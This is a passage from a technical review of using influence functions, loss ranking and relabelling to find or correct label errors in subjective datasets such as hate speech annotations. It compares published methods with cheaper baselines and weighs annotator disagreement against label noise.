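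They first tested this on tweets in which each word has a part-of-speech label, such as noun or verb. A language model remained accurate on clean test data when trained with randomly flipped labels, but its accuracy fell steadily as the number of human errors in its training data increased. People tend to make mistakes on particular kinds of text, so a model can learn the mistakes as if they were a rule. Randomly flipped labels had distinctly high losses, while the losses of human errors overlapped much more with those of correct labels.

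Loss ranking still worked well. Chong and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained language model, DeBERTa, and used its loss to rank items it hadn't trained on. They compared this with confident learning, which adjusts a model's probabilities using estimates of how often items labelled as one class belong to another. This table gives the AUPRC on six datasets. The scores aren't comparable between rows, because the share of errors varies.

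| Data | Source of the errors | Confident learning | Loss ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | Real errors | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Amazon reviews | Real errors | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Legal documents | Non-experts' labels | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Words in tweets | Individual annotators, 5% | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| Words in tweets | Crowd majority, 20% | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Sentence pairs | Dissenting labels, 5% | 0.17 | 0.54 |

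Much of the improvement came from the pretrained model. Confident learning used simpler models in this comparison, and adding it to the pretrained models changed the results little. The improvement was small when the errors came from a majority of crowd workers, probably because a model learns a widely shared mistake more easily than one person's.

Chong and colleagues didn't test influence functions. Self-influence depends partly on how badly the model fits a label, so it would probably also detect human errors less well than random flips. The other factor is how unusual the text is, and whether that would help or hurt remains to be tested.

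#### When the checkers disagree

The film and product reviews are the closest of these tests to hate speech, because they contain real label errors and judging sentiment is subjective. Five crowd workers judged each suspect review, and the original label counted as an error if fewer than three agreed with it. When each method proposed the same number of film reviews, 68% of those from loss ranking had label errors, compared with 41% for confident learning.

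But this definition also counts a review as an error if the workers couldn't agree on its label. Of the 1,310 film reviews that confident learning flagged, 183 had a majority for a different label and 358 had no majority for any label, so about two-thirds of the supposed errors were reviews without an agreed label. Chong and colleagues don't give the same breakdown for loss ranking.

The results also depended on who checked the labels. An earlier team had paid workers to judge the same reviews, but some of those workers spent implausibly little time on them. Chong and colleagues repeated the work with stricter controls, which raised agreement between workers considerably. The first workers had agreed on a new label for 173 film reviews, but only 105 of those had a majority for a new label in the second round. For product reviews, it was 142 out of 302.

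None of the influence studies above measured how many real human errors the scores find in subjective data. HateXplain would suit such a test because three workers labelled each post. Researchers could rank posts by self-influence, by how much they harm predictions on a trusted set, and by their loss under a model that wasn't trained on them. People could then check the same number of posts from the top of each list and from a random sample, without knowing where each post came from. They should be able to record that more than one label is defensible, since a disputed post isn't necessarily mislabelled.

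### Showing the annotator a conflicting example

A ranking shows an annotator which post to check but not why its label looks wrong. *Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations* (Teso et al., 2021) proposes CINCER, a method that shows the suspect example beside a training example that conflicts with it. The annotator can then correct either label or both.

CINCER chooses the conflicting example with a calculation closely related to an influence score. It multiplies the gradients of the two examples and corrects for curvature, using the Fisher information matrix instead of the Hessian. The Fisher matrix measures how sensitive the model's predicted probabilities are to each parameter, and its curvature is never negative.

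For example, suppose the training data contains "I hate boomers" labelled as normal and the same sentence about another age group labelled as hateful. If a ranked list included only the first post, an annotator might reasonably approve its label and never check the second, which could be the mistake. An annotator who saw both posts could notice that the labels conflict and decide whether to change either one.

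The annotator might also decide that both labels are right, perhaps because the posts target different groups or come from different contexts. The conflicting example explains why the label was flagged, but the conflict could equally come from a distinction that the model hasn't learned.

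## Have other ways of feeding influence back into training worked?

Most of these methods beat ordinary training in their own tests, but few clearly beat an alternative that needs less compute. In the strongest result, comparing gradients found more disguised toxic comments than ranking posts by loss did. Full influence functions did only about as well as loss ranking. Many of the other gains were measured on data that researchers had corrupted on purpose.

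### Removing harmful examples

The simplest rule is to delete every training example with a positive (harmful) score on a validation set. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Less Is Better*, compared this rule, known as data dropout, with a more cautious method of their own, UIDS. It draws a random sample in which harmful examples are less likely to appear. One version uses the probability

1 / (1 + exp(αS/R))

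where *S* is the example's total score over the validation set and *R* is the gap between the highest and lowest totals. The number α controls how steeply the probability falls as the score rises.

They tested both rules with logistic regression on 14 datasets, including text, images and advertising clicks, and kept 95% of the training data. This version of UIDS gave a lower test loss than training on all the data for 12 of the 14 datasets. The gains were mostly small, and on eight datasets the loss changed by less than 0.3%. On News20, a text dataset, the loss fell from 0.513 to 0.508. Data dropout raised the test loss on nine datasets, including one of advertising clicks where the loss rose by more than a quarter.

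A positive influence score, which marks a training example as harmful, is a poor reason on its own to delete the example. At a minimum of the training loss, the training gradients sum to zero, so the influence scores of all training examples on any given input do too. Unless every score is zero, some examples must therefore count as harmful, even if every label is correct.

Wang and colleagues compared UIDS with random removal, which it usually beat, but not with removing the examples with the highest loss.

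A related method measures influence on the group of inputs that the model handles worst. *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection* uses TRAK scores to remove the training examples that most harm the model's performance on this group. The paper reports better results for the worst group than several standard methods, and its method removes fewer examples than balancing the data would. A developer could use the same approach if, for example, a hate speech classifier did badly on posts about older people.

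### Replacing harmful labels

Deleting a mislabelled post also throws away its text, which could still be useful with a different label. *Resolving Training Biases via Influence-based Data Relabeling* (Kong, Shen and Huang, 2022) therefore proposed RDIA, which relabels harmful training examples and retrains the model.

Let *S* be an example's influence score on the average validation loss, *p* the probability the model gives to its current label, and *n* the number of training examples. With two classes and cross-entropy loss, the predicted changes in validation loss are

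removal: −S/n

relabelling: −S / (n(1 − p))

The second formula follows from the gradients. Switching to the opposite label multiplies the example's gradient by −p/(1 − p), so its new score is −Sp/(1 − p). Subtracting the old score *S* gives −S/(1 − p).

Because 1 − *p* is less than 1, relabelling a harmful example always has a larger predicted benefit than removing it. Kong and colleagues extend this to a theorem that relabelling all the harmful examples gives a lower test loss than removing them. The theorem assumes that the validation set represents the test data, that each change is small enough for a linear estimate to be accurate, and that the combined effect of the changes is the sum of their separate effects. In practice, it only guarantees that relabelling gives a lower estimated test loss, and retraining may give a different result.

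Suppose two posts in a training set of 10,000 both have a score of +5, so removing either should lower the loss by 0.0005. Relabelling a post should lower the loss by about 0.00056 if the model gives its current label a probability of 0.1, and by 0.005 if that probability is 0.9. Among posts with equal scores, the formula therefore predicts the largest reduction from changing labels the model already agrees with, whereas ranking by loss would put those labels last. Kong and colleagues argue that such examples do more damage because the model has learned from them. On a subjective task, though, the rule could change labels on which the annotators and the classifier agree.

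With three or more classes, RDIA changes the training loss from −log *p* to −log(1 − *p*), which pushes the model away from the old label without choosing a replacement. If a post labelled hateful were harmful as a training example, RDIA would treat it as "not hateful", without choosing between offensive and normal.

With logistic regression, RDIA had or tied for the lowest test loss on nine of ten datasets with their original labels. On News20, the loss was 0.516 with ordinary training, 0.508 with UIDS and 0.501 with RDIA. Results for neural networks were mixed. On CIFAR-10 photographs, RDIA lowered the loss from 0.77 to 0.61 for one network and raised it from 1.16 to 1.26 for a weaker one. UIDS and RDIA scored far lower than InfFeed in tests by Banerjee and colleagues, but those two methods had to use fixed BERT representations.

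The gains were much larger on handwritten 1s and 7s with flipped labels. RDIA cut the test loss from 1.60 to 0.04 with 80% of the labels flipped, and from 0.69 to 0.04 with half flipped. Randomly flipping half the labels in a two-class task removes all the information in them, so the improvement must have come from the correct labels in the validation set. For logistic regression, Kong and colleagues set aside 30% of the training data for validation. Anyone with that many trusted labels could train on them alone, but the experiments don't include this comparison.

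Ranking examples by loss is another fast alternative to influence functions. Finding harmful examples with influence functions took 4 to 5 hours for a small network on MNIST and 7 to 9 hours for a larger one on CIFAR-10, while ranking by loss took less than a second. Kong and colleagues also built a version of RDIA that relabels high-loss examples during training. With 40% of CIFAR-10 labels wrong, it reached 77% accuracy, compared with 56% for ordinary training and 74% for the best competing method. They compared the running times of the two versions of RDIA but not their accuracy, so it is unclear whether the extra hours improve accuracy.

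Retraining on the model's own predicted labels, a control missing from the InfFeed experiments, would be a useful comparison here too. Das, Dhillon and colleagues prove that such retraining can improve accuracy in a simplified two-class setting with random label errors (*Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy*).

### Correcting flipped labels in rounds

Mozes and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-Based Automated Iterative Recovery for Parameter-Efficient Tuning*, tried relabelling on offensive dialogue. Their method, G-BAIR, changes only 20 labels at a time:

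1. Train a classifier on 1,000 examples, 30% of which have flipped labels.
2. Run it on 500 correctly labelled validation examples and collect its mistakes.
3. For each mistake, use TracIn to find the three most influential training examples.
4. Flip the labels of the 20 training examples that come up most often, then start again with the new labels.

Prompt tuning kept the gradients small because it leaves the language model unchanged and trains only a short list of numbers placed before the text. The table gives the AUPRC on the test set, using the best of ten rounds for the last three columns. The comparison methods choose 20 examples at random or those closest in meaning to the mistakes.

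| Data and model | Correct labels | 30% flipped | Random choice | Similar meaning | G-BAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, T5 Base | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Standard, T5 XXL | 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| Standard, PaLM 62B | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Adversarial, T5 Base | 0.91 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| Adversarial, T5 XXL | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
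| Adversarial, PaLM 62B | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

G-BAIR did best in every row, by a wide margin for the two T5 models. The flipped labels hurt PaLM, the largest model, much less, so there was less performance to recover.

Only 38% to 53% of the examples that G-BAIR picked had flipped labels. At 40%, flipping the labels of 20 picked examples would correct 8 and make 12 wrong, leaving four more wrong labels than before. The models improved anyway. The picks may have been more accurate in the early rounds than on average, or the corrected labels may have mattered more than the ones made wrong. The changes may also have helped the models on the validation examples without making the labels more accurate.

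The method depends on 3,000 correctly labelled validation examples, three times as many as in the training set. Training on them directly would be a natural comparison, even though only about 10% of them are offensive. Mozes and colleagues also didn't report a comparison with loss ranking in their main results.

Some of the original labels look doubtful too. One classifier wrongly marked as offensive a remark about a girlfriend who loves to hunt. The training example that most influenced this prediction was "that sounds like bad coffee", which annotators had labelled offensive.

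### Finding disguised toxic comments

A toxicity classifier can learn to miss insults that contain no obviously offensive words if its training data labels them as harmless. Han and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Fortifying Toxic Speech Detectors Against Veiled Toxicity*, used a small number of known examples of such insults to find more in the training data.

They first trained a BERT model to imitate Perspective API, a toxicity detector from Jigsaw and Google. The training set had 8,000 harmless posts, 2,000 openly offensive ones and 2,000 disguised offensive ones mislabelled as harmless. The model recognised 97% of openly offensive test posts but only 1% of disguised ones.

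Han and Tsvetkov then took 100 other disguised posts as probes. For each probe, they calculated the loss for the wrong label, harmless, and looked for training posts that lowered this loss, since those posts had presumably taught the model its mistake. They ranked the training posts labelled harmless in four ways, then retrained the model after either simulating a person who checked the top 2,000 and corrected any wrong labels, or flipping all 2,000 labels without checking.

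| Ranking | Disguised posts in the top 2,000 | Checked: disguised posts recognised | Checked: harmless posts recognised | Flipped: disguised posts recognised | Flipped: harmless posts recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar representation | 570 | 16.9% | 98.7% | 29.9% | 85.4% |
| Loss | 775 | 26.7% | 98.2% | 41.5% | 85.2% |
| Influence function | 806 | 28.0% | 98.7% | 41.7% | 87.5% |
| TracIn | 961 | 37.5% | 97.6% | 51.1% | 87.6% |

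A random selection would contain about 400 disguised posts. Influence functions beat loss ranking by only 1.3 points, which could easily be chance with 1,000 disguised posts in the test set. TracIn beat loss ranking by almost 11 points, which is too large a difference for sampling error in the test set to explain. TracIn also doesn't need an inverse Hessian.

Flipping all the labels caught more disguised insults but wrongly flagged many more harmless posts. Suppose a platform receives 10,000 posts, of which 100 are disguised insults and the rest harmless. With TracIn and human checking, the classifier would catch about 38 insults and wrongly flag about 240 harmless posts. With automatic flipping, it would catch about 51 and wrongly flag about 1,230. More than half of the posts whose labels were flipped were harmless.

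This experiment is closer to real moderation than most, because the mislabelled posts were ones an existing detector had missed. The main comparison leaves out the easy option of adding the 100 probes to the training set with the correct label. With all 2,000 disguised posts correctly labelled, the model recognised 76% of the disguised posts in the test set, so TracIn with human checking recovered about half of the possible gain.

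### Penalising the wrong kind of influence

Some methods change the training loss instead of the labels. *Influence Tuning* (Han and Tsvetkov, 2021) starts from a known shortcut, such as a hate speech classifier relying on whether a post begins with "I hate".

Take one training post as a probe, along with two groups of training posts that share its label. Posts in group A also share the shortcut feature, while those in group B don't. If the classifier ignores the shortcut, both groups should influence the probe about equally. Influence tuning therefore adds a training phase that minimises

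(average influence of A − average influence of B)²

It alternates this phase with ordinary fine-tuning. Here influence means the product of two gradients scaled to the same length, so computing it doesn't require an inverse Hessian. Minimising the penalty still requires second derivatives, because the penalty contains gradients.

A simpler version, embedding tuning, avoids this by using only the output weights for the correct class. For these weights, each gradient is a multiple of the network's representation of the text, so scaling the gradients to the same length makes the influence equal to the cosine similarity between the two texts' representations. The penalty then pushes the network to make its representations of texts with the same label equally similar, whether or not the texts share the shortcut.

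They tested both versions on two artificial tasks. In the first, BERT had to tell short sentences from long ones, and a word added at the start matched the right answer in 90% of the training data but only half of the test data. In the second, the right answer depended on the form of the main verb, but a surface feature of word order almost always predicted the answer during training. The table gives test accuracy, averaged over five runs.

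| Training method | Sentence length | Verb form |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial training | 78.4% | 83.4% |
| Influence tuning | 80.5% | 88.2% |
| Embedding tuning | 82.2% | 87.5% |

Adversarial training penalises the network if a second classifier can recover the shortcut from its representations. Both new methods did better, but influence tuning had no clear advantage over embedding tuning, which doesn't need second derivatives. The improvement probably comes from telling the model which feature to ignore.

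That information takes work to collect. When Han and Tsvetkov marked the shortcut in only 5% of the training data, influence tuning scored 78.2% and 81.7%, which still beat ordinary fine-tuning but not adversarial training with the whole dataset marked. These averages exclude runs that failed to learn the training data.

In *Right for Better Reasons* (2021), Shao, Skryagin and colleagues used a different penalty that applied to parts of the input. They calculated how changing each pixel of a training image would change the model's parameters, again without the inverse Hessian. They multiplied this by the pixel's effect on the prediction and penalised the result wherever simulated user feedback marked the pixel as irrelevant.

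One test used photographs of horses and dogs, where a source tag in the corner often revealed which animal was shown. To check what the model relied on, Shao and colleagues scrambled either the irrelevant region or the rest of the picture. A good model should classify accurately when the irrelevant region is scrambled and poorly when the rest is. They ran the same check on photographs of healthy and diseased leaves, where the background was irrelevant.

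| Test | No feedback | Penalty on input gradients | Influence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, irrelevant region scrambled | 71% | 81% | 84% |
| Animals, the rest scrambled | 74% | 65% | 76% |
| Leaves, irrelevant region scrambled | 50% | 54% | 62% |
| Leaves, the rest scrambled | 70% | 54% | 51% |

The influence penalty worked as intended on the leaf images. On the animal images, it raised accuracy on the relevant parts, but the model still classified 76% of images correctly when those parts were scrambled. With the simpler penalty on input gradients, the model classified only 65% of them correctly, so that penalty did more to remove the shortcut.

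Developers may not know which feature the model is exploiting as a shortcut. In *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence*, Jung, Song and colleagues (2024) looked for training images that contradict the shortcut, to fine-tune the model on them. Ordinary self-influence usually found them with a precision below 25%. A seagull in a desert contradicts the link between seagulls and the sea, but it still looks like a seagull, so it stands out less than a wrong label would. Calculating self-influence after only five passes through the data worked better, because the model had learned the shortcut but little else.

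### Asking people about influential examples

*Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) describes HILDIF, a text classification method that uses a fast approximation of influence functions to find training examples that support a prediction. A user then judges whether each example deserves its level of influence. HILDIF makes extra copies of the relevant examples with some words replaced by synonyms, and the model trains on these too.

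A moderator might see that posts attacking other age groups and a post about hating Mondays influenced the prediction for "I hate boomers". Approving only the posts about age groups would add extra copies of them to the training data. Adding several copies is a much larger change than the influence formula assumes.

Extra training data can help whether or not influence functions are used to select it. A fair test would have another group of users judge the nearest neighbours, and would make the same number of synonym copies.

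### Human preference data

Companies train language models on people's choices between two responses. A reward model learns to predict these choices by giving each response a score *r*, and its loss on one choice is

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

where σ turns the difference between the scores into a probability. The language model then trains to produce responses with high scores. People disagree about which response is better, much as they disagree about hate speech, and an influence score can estimate how one person's choice affects the reward model.

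In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether such scores can find biased choices. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B as the reward model on 15,000 comparisons from a dataset Anthropic collected. In one experiment, they flipped 6.6% of the labels to favour longer responses, and in another, 4.2% to favour flattering or overly agreeable ones. They validated the first with 2,629 comparisons where the better response was concise, and the second with 171 where it was free of flattery. They counted a training choice as biased if it raised the validation loss by more than a set threshold.

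Influence functions detected both biases better than several outlier-detection methods and GPT-4o, which is now several generations old. Min and colleagues compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes to make the calculation feasible.

They also applied the method to the original data. Human annotators judged 47 of 100 flagged comparisons to be mislabelled. But *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (Fein and Aranguiz-Dias, 2025) cites an estimate that 20% to 40% of preference data is noisy. If so, a random sample of 100 might already contain 20 to 40 such comparisons.

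In another experiment, Min and colleagues simulated two labellers, an expert called Alice and a less skilled one called Bob. Alice labels the validation data, and influence scores show which of Bob's choices raise or lower the loss on Alice's labels. Bob then adjusts his strategy to match hers more closely. Because both labellers were simulated, the experiment doesn't show whether people can learn from such scores. If Alice and Bob labelled some of the same comparisons, Bob could also learn from the ones where they disagreed.

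Fein and Aranguiz-Dias removed harmful comparisons and retrained the reward model. They used about 8,500 pairs of short summaries, a model with one billion parameters, and 100 validation pairs. Of the several removal rates they tried, removing 10% of the data worked best, with a 1.5% gain in accuracy, but this was not statistically significant on 1,000 test pairs. They had also discarded the source texts, so the model couldn't check the summaries for accuracy.

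Removing the comparisons that gradient similarity ranked as most harmful worked about as well as removing random ones, so influence functions seemed better at finding bad data. But the two methods largely agreed on which comparisons were most harmful. If both methods removed many of the same comparisons, chance could explain much of the difference in accuracy.

Gradient similarity was better than influence functions at finding the most helpful data. Removing the 30% of examples it ranked most helpful reduced the reward model's accuracy to chance, while removing the top 30% by influence left it about 56% accurate. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias speculate that curvature matters more for harmful examples. But TracIn, which doesn't use curvature, found more of the harmful examples in the search for disguised toxic comments.

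### Overfitting the validation set

Influence scores measure harm to particular validation examples. Even if no training post did any general harm, many would still get positive scores with only 100 validation posts, because of peculiarities in those 100. Deleting or relabelling the training posts with positive scores would lower the validation loss without making the classifier any better on new posts.

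Kong and colleagues measured this on handwritten 1s and 7s with 40% of the training labels wrong. Without any changes, the test loss was 0.52.

| Validation examples | RDIA, validation loss | RDIA, test loss | UIDS, test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| 200 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| 500 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.24 |

With 100 validation examples, RDIA's test loss was five times its validation loss. The relabelling still helped, but much less than the validation loss suggested. As the validation set grew, the test loss fell by three-quarters, while the validation loss barely changed.

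*Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (Yang, Xu and Yu, 2023) found that changing fewer than 2% of the training labels was enough to reverse a chosen prediction in simple two-class models. Because relabelling can so easily fit chosen examples, researchers need a separate test set that isn't used to calculate scores or choose how many labels to change.

### Effects that don't add up

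UIDS and RDIA estimate the effect of many changes by adding up the effects of making each one alone. The sum can be wrong even if each estimate is exact. Suppose a model predicts the mean of ten numbers, eight 0s and two 10s. The mean is 2. Removing one 10 lowers it to 1.11, a fall of 0.89. Adding up the effects of removing each 10 therefore gives a fall of 1.78, but removing both lowers the mean by 2.

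The error can be much larger for neural networks. Rubinstein and Hopkins report in *Rescaled Influence Functions* that influence functions tend to underestimate the effect of removing data when a model has about as many parameters as training examples, or more. InfFeed's BERT classifier has more than a thousand parameters per training example.

Making many changes at once can also overcorrect the model. If a dozen "I hate" posts make the classifier too quick to label the boomers post as hateful, relabelling three of them might fix the problem. The other nine would still have positive scores, because those were computed on the original model, and relabelling them too could make the classifier miss real hate speech.

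Kong and colleagues saw a similar reversal on the handwritten digits when no labels had been flipped. Relabelling the 71 most harmful of 11,684 examples lowered the test loss from 0.025 to 0.021. Relabelling 530 raised it to 0.090, although all 530 had positive scores and the theorem predicted a further improvement. Errors in the scores and overfitting to the validation set may have contributed.

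Changing a few labels at a time and recalculating the scores, as G-BAIR does, reduces this problem, but every batch of changes requires another round of training and scoring.

### Which gains survive a cheaper alternative

| Method | Cheaper alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UIDS | Removing random examples | Usually better, but often by very little |
| RDIA | Relabelling by loss | Accuracy not compared; loss ranking far faster |
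| G-BAIR | Relabelling or removing texts with similar meaning | Better in all six tests, once by only 0.01 |
| Influence functions for disguised toxicity | Loss ranking | No clear difference |
| TracIn for disguised toxicity | Loss ranking | Clearly better |
| Influence tuning | Embedding tuning | Better on one task, worse on the other |
| Influence penalty on pixels | Penalty on input gradients | Better on leaves, mixed on animals |
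| Pruning preference data | Removing random examples | Slightly better at one removal rate |

TracIn's result on disguised toxicity is the most convincing for subjective labelling, because it beat loss ranking on text that people had judged offensive. Its advantage probably comes from the 100 probes, which specify the kind of mistake to look for. G-BAIR's gains are also large, but its validation pool held three times as many labels as its training set. Some of the benefit might disappear if the rival methods could train on those validation labels.

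## When annotators disagree, is a changed label a better label?

Changing a disputed post's label improves the label only if the original was a mistake. InfFeed's vote can't distinguish a mistake from a difference in judgement. A higher macro F1 doesn't show that the new labels are better either, because the test labels are usually majority votes too.

### Noise or judgement

One view is that every post has a correct label and that disagreement is mostly noise. *Improving Label Quality by Jointly Modeling Items and Annotators* (2021) notes that most machine learning tacitly assumes this. Work on influence functions often does too. Zhu and Cangelosi, for example, treat wrong labels from non-expert crowd workers as a quality problem that a bigger budget could have prevented. If similar posts have the same correct label, the labels of a post's neighbours are evidence about its correct label,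 and InfFeed's vote makes sense.

Xiao, Zhou and colleagues give this view some support in *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Natural Language Understanding* (2025). They argue that annotators often mislabel posts because they see only one post and know nothing about its writer. When they relabelled stance with two more tweets by the same person as context, they changed 156 of 491 labels. Many of the tweets used the hashtag #repealthe8th, which called for the repeal of Ireland's constitutional ban on abortion. The original annotators had often mistakenly labelled these tweets as opposing legal abortion.

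They also re-annotated 76 disputed posts from HateXplain and changed 37 labels, or 48.7%. This is weaker evidence of mistakes, because the three annotators had written the paper and used the United Nations definition of hate speech, which the original annotators hadn't. Their agreement before discussion was only 0.52 on Krippendorff's α, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The extra tweets raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the new hate speech labels only from 63% to 66%, a difference of two posts, compared with a rise from 69% to 92% for stance.

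Even for stance, the corrections came from learning more about the writer. A vote among other people's posts doesn't provide that information.

The opposing view is that much of the disagreement is label variation, and forcing a single answer discards information. Barbara Plank introduced the term "human label variation" in 2022. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *Position*, distinguish it from errors such as misclicks and misread instructions, which better training and clearer guidelines can reduce. They compare label variation to a split court, which issues one binding ruling but keeps the dissenting opinions on record. Aida Davani, Mitchell Gordon and their co-workers have built classifiers that model annotators individually to preserve such disagreement.

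Both sides accept that datasets contain some mistakes and some real differences in judgement, and mainly disagree about the proportions. Vague instructions complicate the dispute, since two careful people may have different definitions of hate speech in mind. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) recommends that researchers who want to limit disagreement decide on the limits explicitly before labelling begins.

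Clearer instructions don't always produce agreement, though. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) studied 9,553 bullying comments from Instagram. Five annotators had graded each comment's severity using a rubric with examples, and all five chose the same level for only 4.1% of the comments.

### Where HateXplain's annotators disagree

The most direct evidence on hate speech comes from *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026), which found that annotators disagreed on 48.7% of HateXplain's 15,383 training posts. Of the 950 disputed posts in the test set, 42.6% were split only between hateful and offensive, more than the third we would expect if the three possible pairs of labels were equally common. Still, most of the disputed posts had at least one vote for normal.

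They trained BERT in three ways: on majority labels, on vote shares, and with a separate output layer for each of 106 annotators. They averaged the third model's 106 outputs to get one prediction.

| | Majority labels | Vote shares | Separate annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, agreed posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy, disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy, disputed posts labelled offensive | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
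| Confidence when wrong on hateful/offensive splits | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

Neither alternative closed the gap between agreed and disputed posts. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the problem has to be addressed earlier, by changing how people label the data, such as having them grade harm on a scale from 1 to 5.

The gap is less damning than it looks. The study appears to score accuracy against majority labels, and HateXplain's standard splits leave out posts with three different labels, so every disputed post has a two-to-one vote. Even the post's own annotators match its majority label only 67% of the time. The model trained on majority labels matched the majority on 58% of disputed posts and the minority on 29%. That is a ratio of two to one, the same as the annotators' votes. (The paper also puts the share matching the majority at about 70%, but this seems to include predictions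 that matched none of the annotators.)

The result for separate annotators is also weak evidence of whether the model learned individual views. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that averaging 106 outputs merges those views again.

They also checked whether careless reading could explain the disagreement. HateXplain's annotators had highlighted the words that justified their labels. For posts split between hateful and offensive, the researchers measured each pair's overlap by dividing the number of words both annotators had highlighted by the number either had highlighted. The overlap averaged 0.59 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.57 for pairs who chose the same one. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words but chose different labels.

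This makes inattention a less likely explanation, but people who notice the same words can still understand the instructions differently. Muhumuza and colleagues caution that three annotators per post are too few to separate real differences in judgement from noise, because one person misreading a post also produces a two-to-one vote.

### What a vote does to a disputed post

Suppose three annotators labelled "I hate boomers" offensive, offensive and hateful, so its gold label is offensive. The post is then relabelled by a vote over the gold labels of five influential posts. Four of these labels are hateful and one is offensive, so the post's label changes to hateful.

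The annotators may have been more evenly divided than four to one, since each of those gold labels may come from a split vote. If each of the four hateful posts had two votes for hateful and one for offensive, and all three annotators called the fifth post offensive, the individual votes would be eight to seven for hateful. With the three votes on the boomers post itself, the count would be nine to nine.

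The new label, hateful, matches one annotator's vote and disagrees with the two who chose offensive. The table shows the distance between each possible training label and the annotators' vote shares, which are 0.33 for hateful and 0.67 for offensive. The distance is the sum of the squared differences over the classes.

| Training label | Annotators who chose it | Distance from the vote shares |
|---|---|---|
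| Offensive (original) | 2 of 3 | 0.22 |
| Hateful (after the vote) | 1 of 3 | 0.89 |
| Vote shares | Keeps all three votes | 0 |

This holds for any post with a majority label, because fewer of the post's own annotators will agree with any other label. The new label could still be right if those annotators made a mistake, but showing that would take evidence other than their votes. If most of the influential posts had been labelled offensive instead, the label would have stayed the same and the vote for hateful would still be missing from the training data.

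The measured score could rise anyway. Suppose the test set contains 100 posts like this one, and the majority label is hateful for 60 of them and offensive for 40. A classifier that has memorised inconsistent training labels might predict hateful for a random 60 of the posts, which gives an expected accuracy of 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%. If relabelling makes the training labels consistent, the classifier might predict hateful for all 100 and score 60%. The eight-point gain would come from never predicting offensive, even for the 40 posts that most annotators labelled offensive.

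This would lower macro F1 within the group from 0.50 to 0.375, because F1 for the offensive class would fall to zero. The drop would be much smaller in a full test set with many clearly offensive posts.

These numbers are invented to illustrate the reasoning. Banerjee and colleagues report small gains for InfFeed but don't report how the annotators had voted on the posts whose labels changed. HateXplain's individual votes are public, so anyone who reruns the method could count how many changes go against a unanimous vote and how many go against a two-to-one vote. They could also score the classifier against each annotator's label as well as the majority label.

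Bisharat and colleagues give a real example of models that differ greatly despite similar majority scores. Their five best models had macro F1 scores between 0.68 and 0.70. One was trained on majority labels and scored 0.685, while an otherwise identical model trained on vote shares scored 0.696. The second model's probabilities were much closer to the annotators' vote shares, with a Brier score of 0.155 instead of 0.294. (The Brier score measures squared differences like those in the table above, so lower is better.) A gain of one or two points in macro F1, such as InfFeed's, is therefore a poor guide to how well a model represents its annotators.

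### Training on the distribution of labels

The simplest alternative is to train on the vote shares. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) argue that when annotators legitimately disagree, their distribution of labels is the correct target and not a noisy estimate of one. They compared training on vote shares with training on majority labels for photographs, politeness and natural language inference. Vote shares raised accuracy from 51.8% to 55.3% on inference and didn't change it significantly on the other two.

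Predictions also moved closer to the annotators' distribution on all three datasets, as measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The paper reports an average reduction of 32%, but its results show 32% for photographs, 16% for politeness and 13% for inference, which average about 20%.

None of those datasets covers hate speech, and the inference data had 100 annotators per item. HateXplain has only three per post, so its vote shares are crude. If half of all possible annotators would call a post hateful and half would call it offensive, three picked at random would all agree a quarter of the time. Some of HateXplain's "agreed" posts would therefore probably be disputed if more people labelled them. *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (2024) also lists the small number of annotators per item as a weakness of such methods.

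Retraining may not be necessary. Bisharat and colleagues took the model trained on majority labels and adjusted its probabilities. The simplest adjustment, temperature scaling, divides the model's class scores by one number to correct overconfidence. A more flexible adjustment uses 12 numbers.

| Model | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 0.294 |
| With temperature scaling | 0.182 |
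| With 12 numbers fitted to majority labels | 0.164 |
| With 12 numbers fitted to vote shares | 0.144 |
| Trained on vote shares, then adjusted in the same way | 0.137 |
| Best possible score, given only five votes per comment | 0.069 |

Most of the improvement came from making the model less confident, which takes almost no computation. Temperature scaling also closed 63% of the gap to the best possible score on an irony dataset and 27% on a dataset of abuse aimed at chatbots. Training on vote shares raised these figures only to 67% and 32%. Any method that uses influence scores to better represent disagreement should therefore have to beat temperature scaling.

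People may also prefer the output of models trained on vote shares. In *Leveraging Annotator Disagreement for Text Classification*, Xu, Theune and Braun (2024) showed 36 people the probabilities from one such model and from a model trained on majority labels. Participants generally found the vote-share model's probabilities more reasonable for both hate speech and abusive conversations, although the survey covered only ten texts for each task.

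A distribution of labels doesn't show who holds which view. In the irony data, the majority label differed between men and women for 26% of the texts. Training on vote shares improved the fit to both groups, but the model still matched men's judgements better than women's, by about the same margin as before.

### Modelling each annotator

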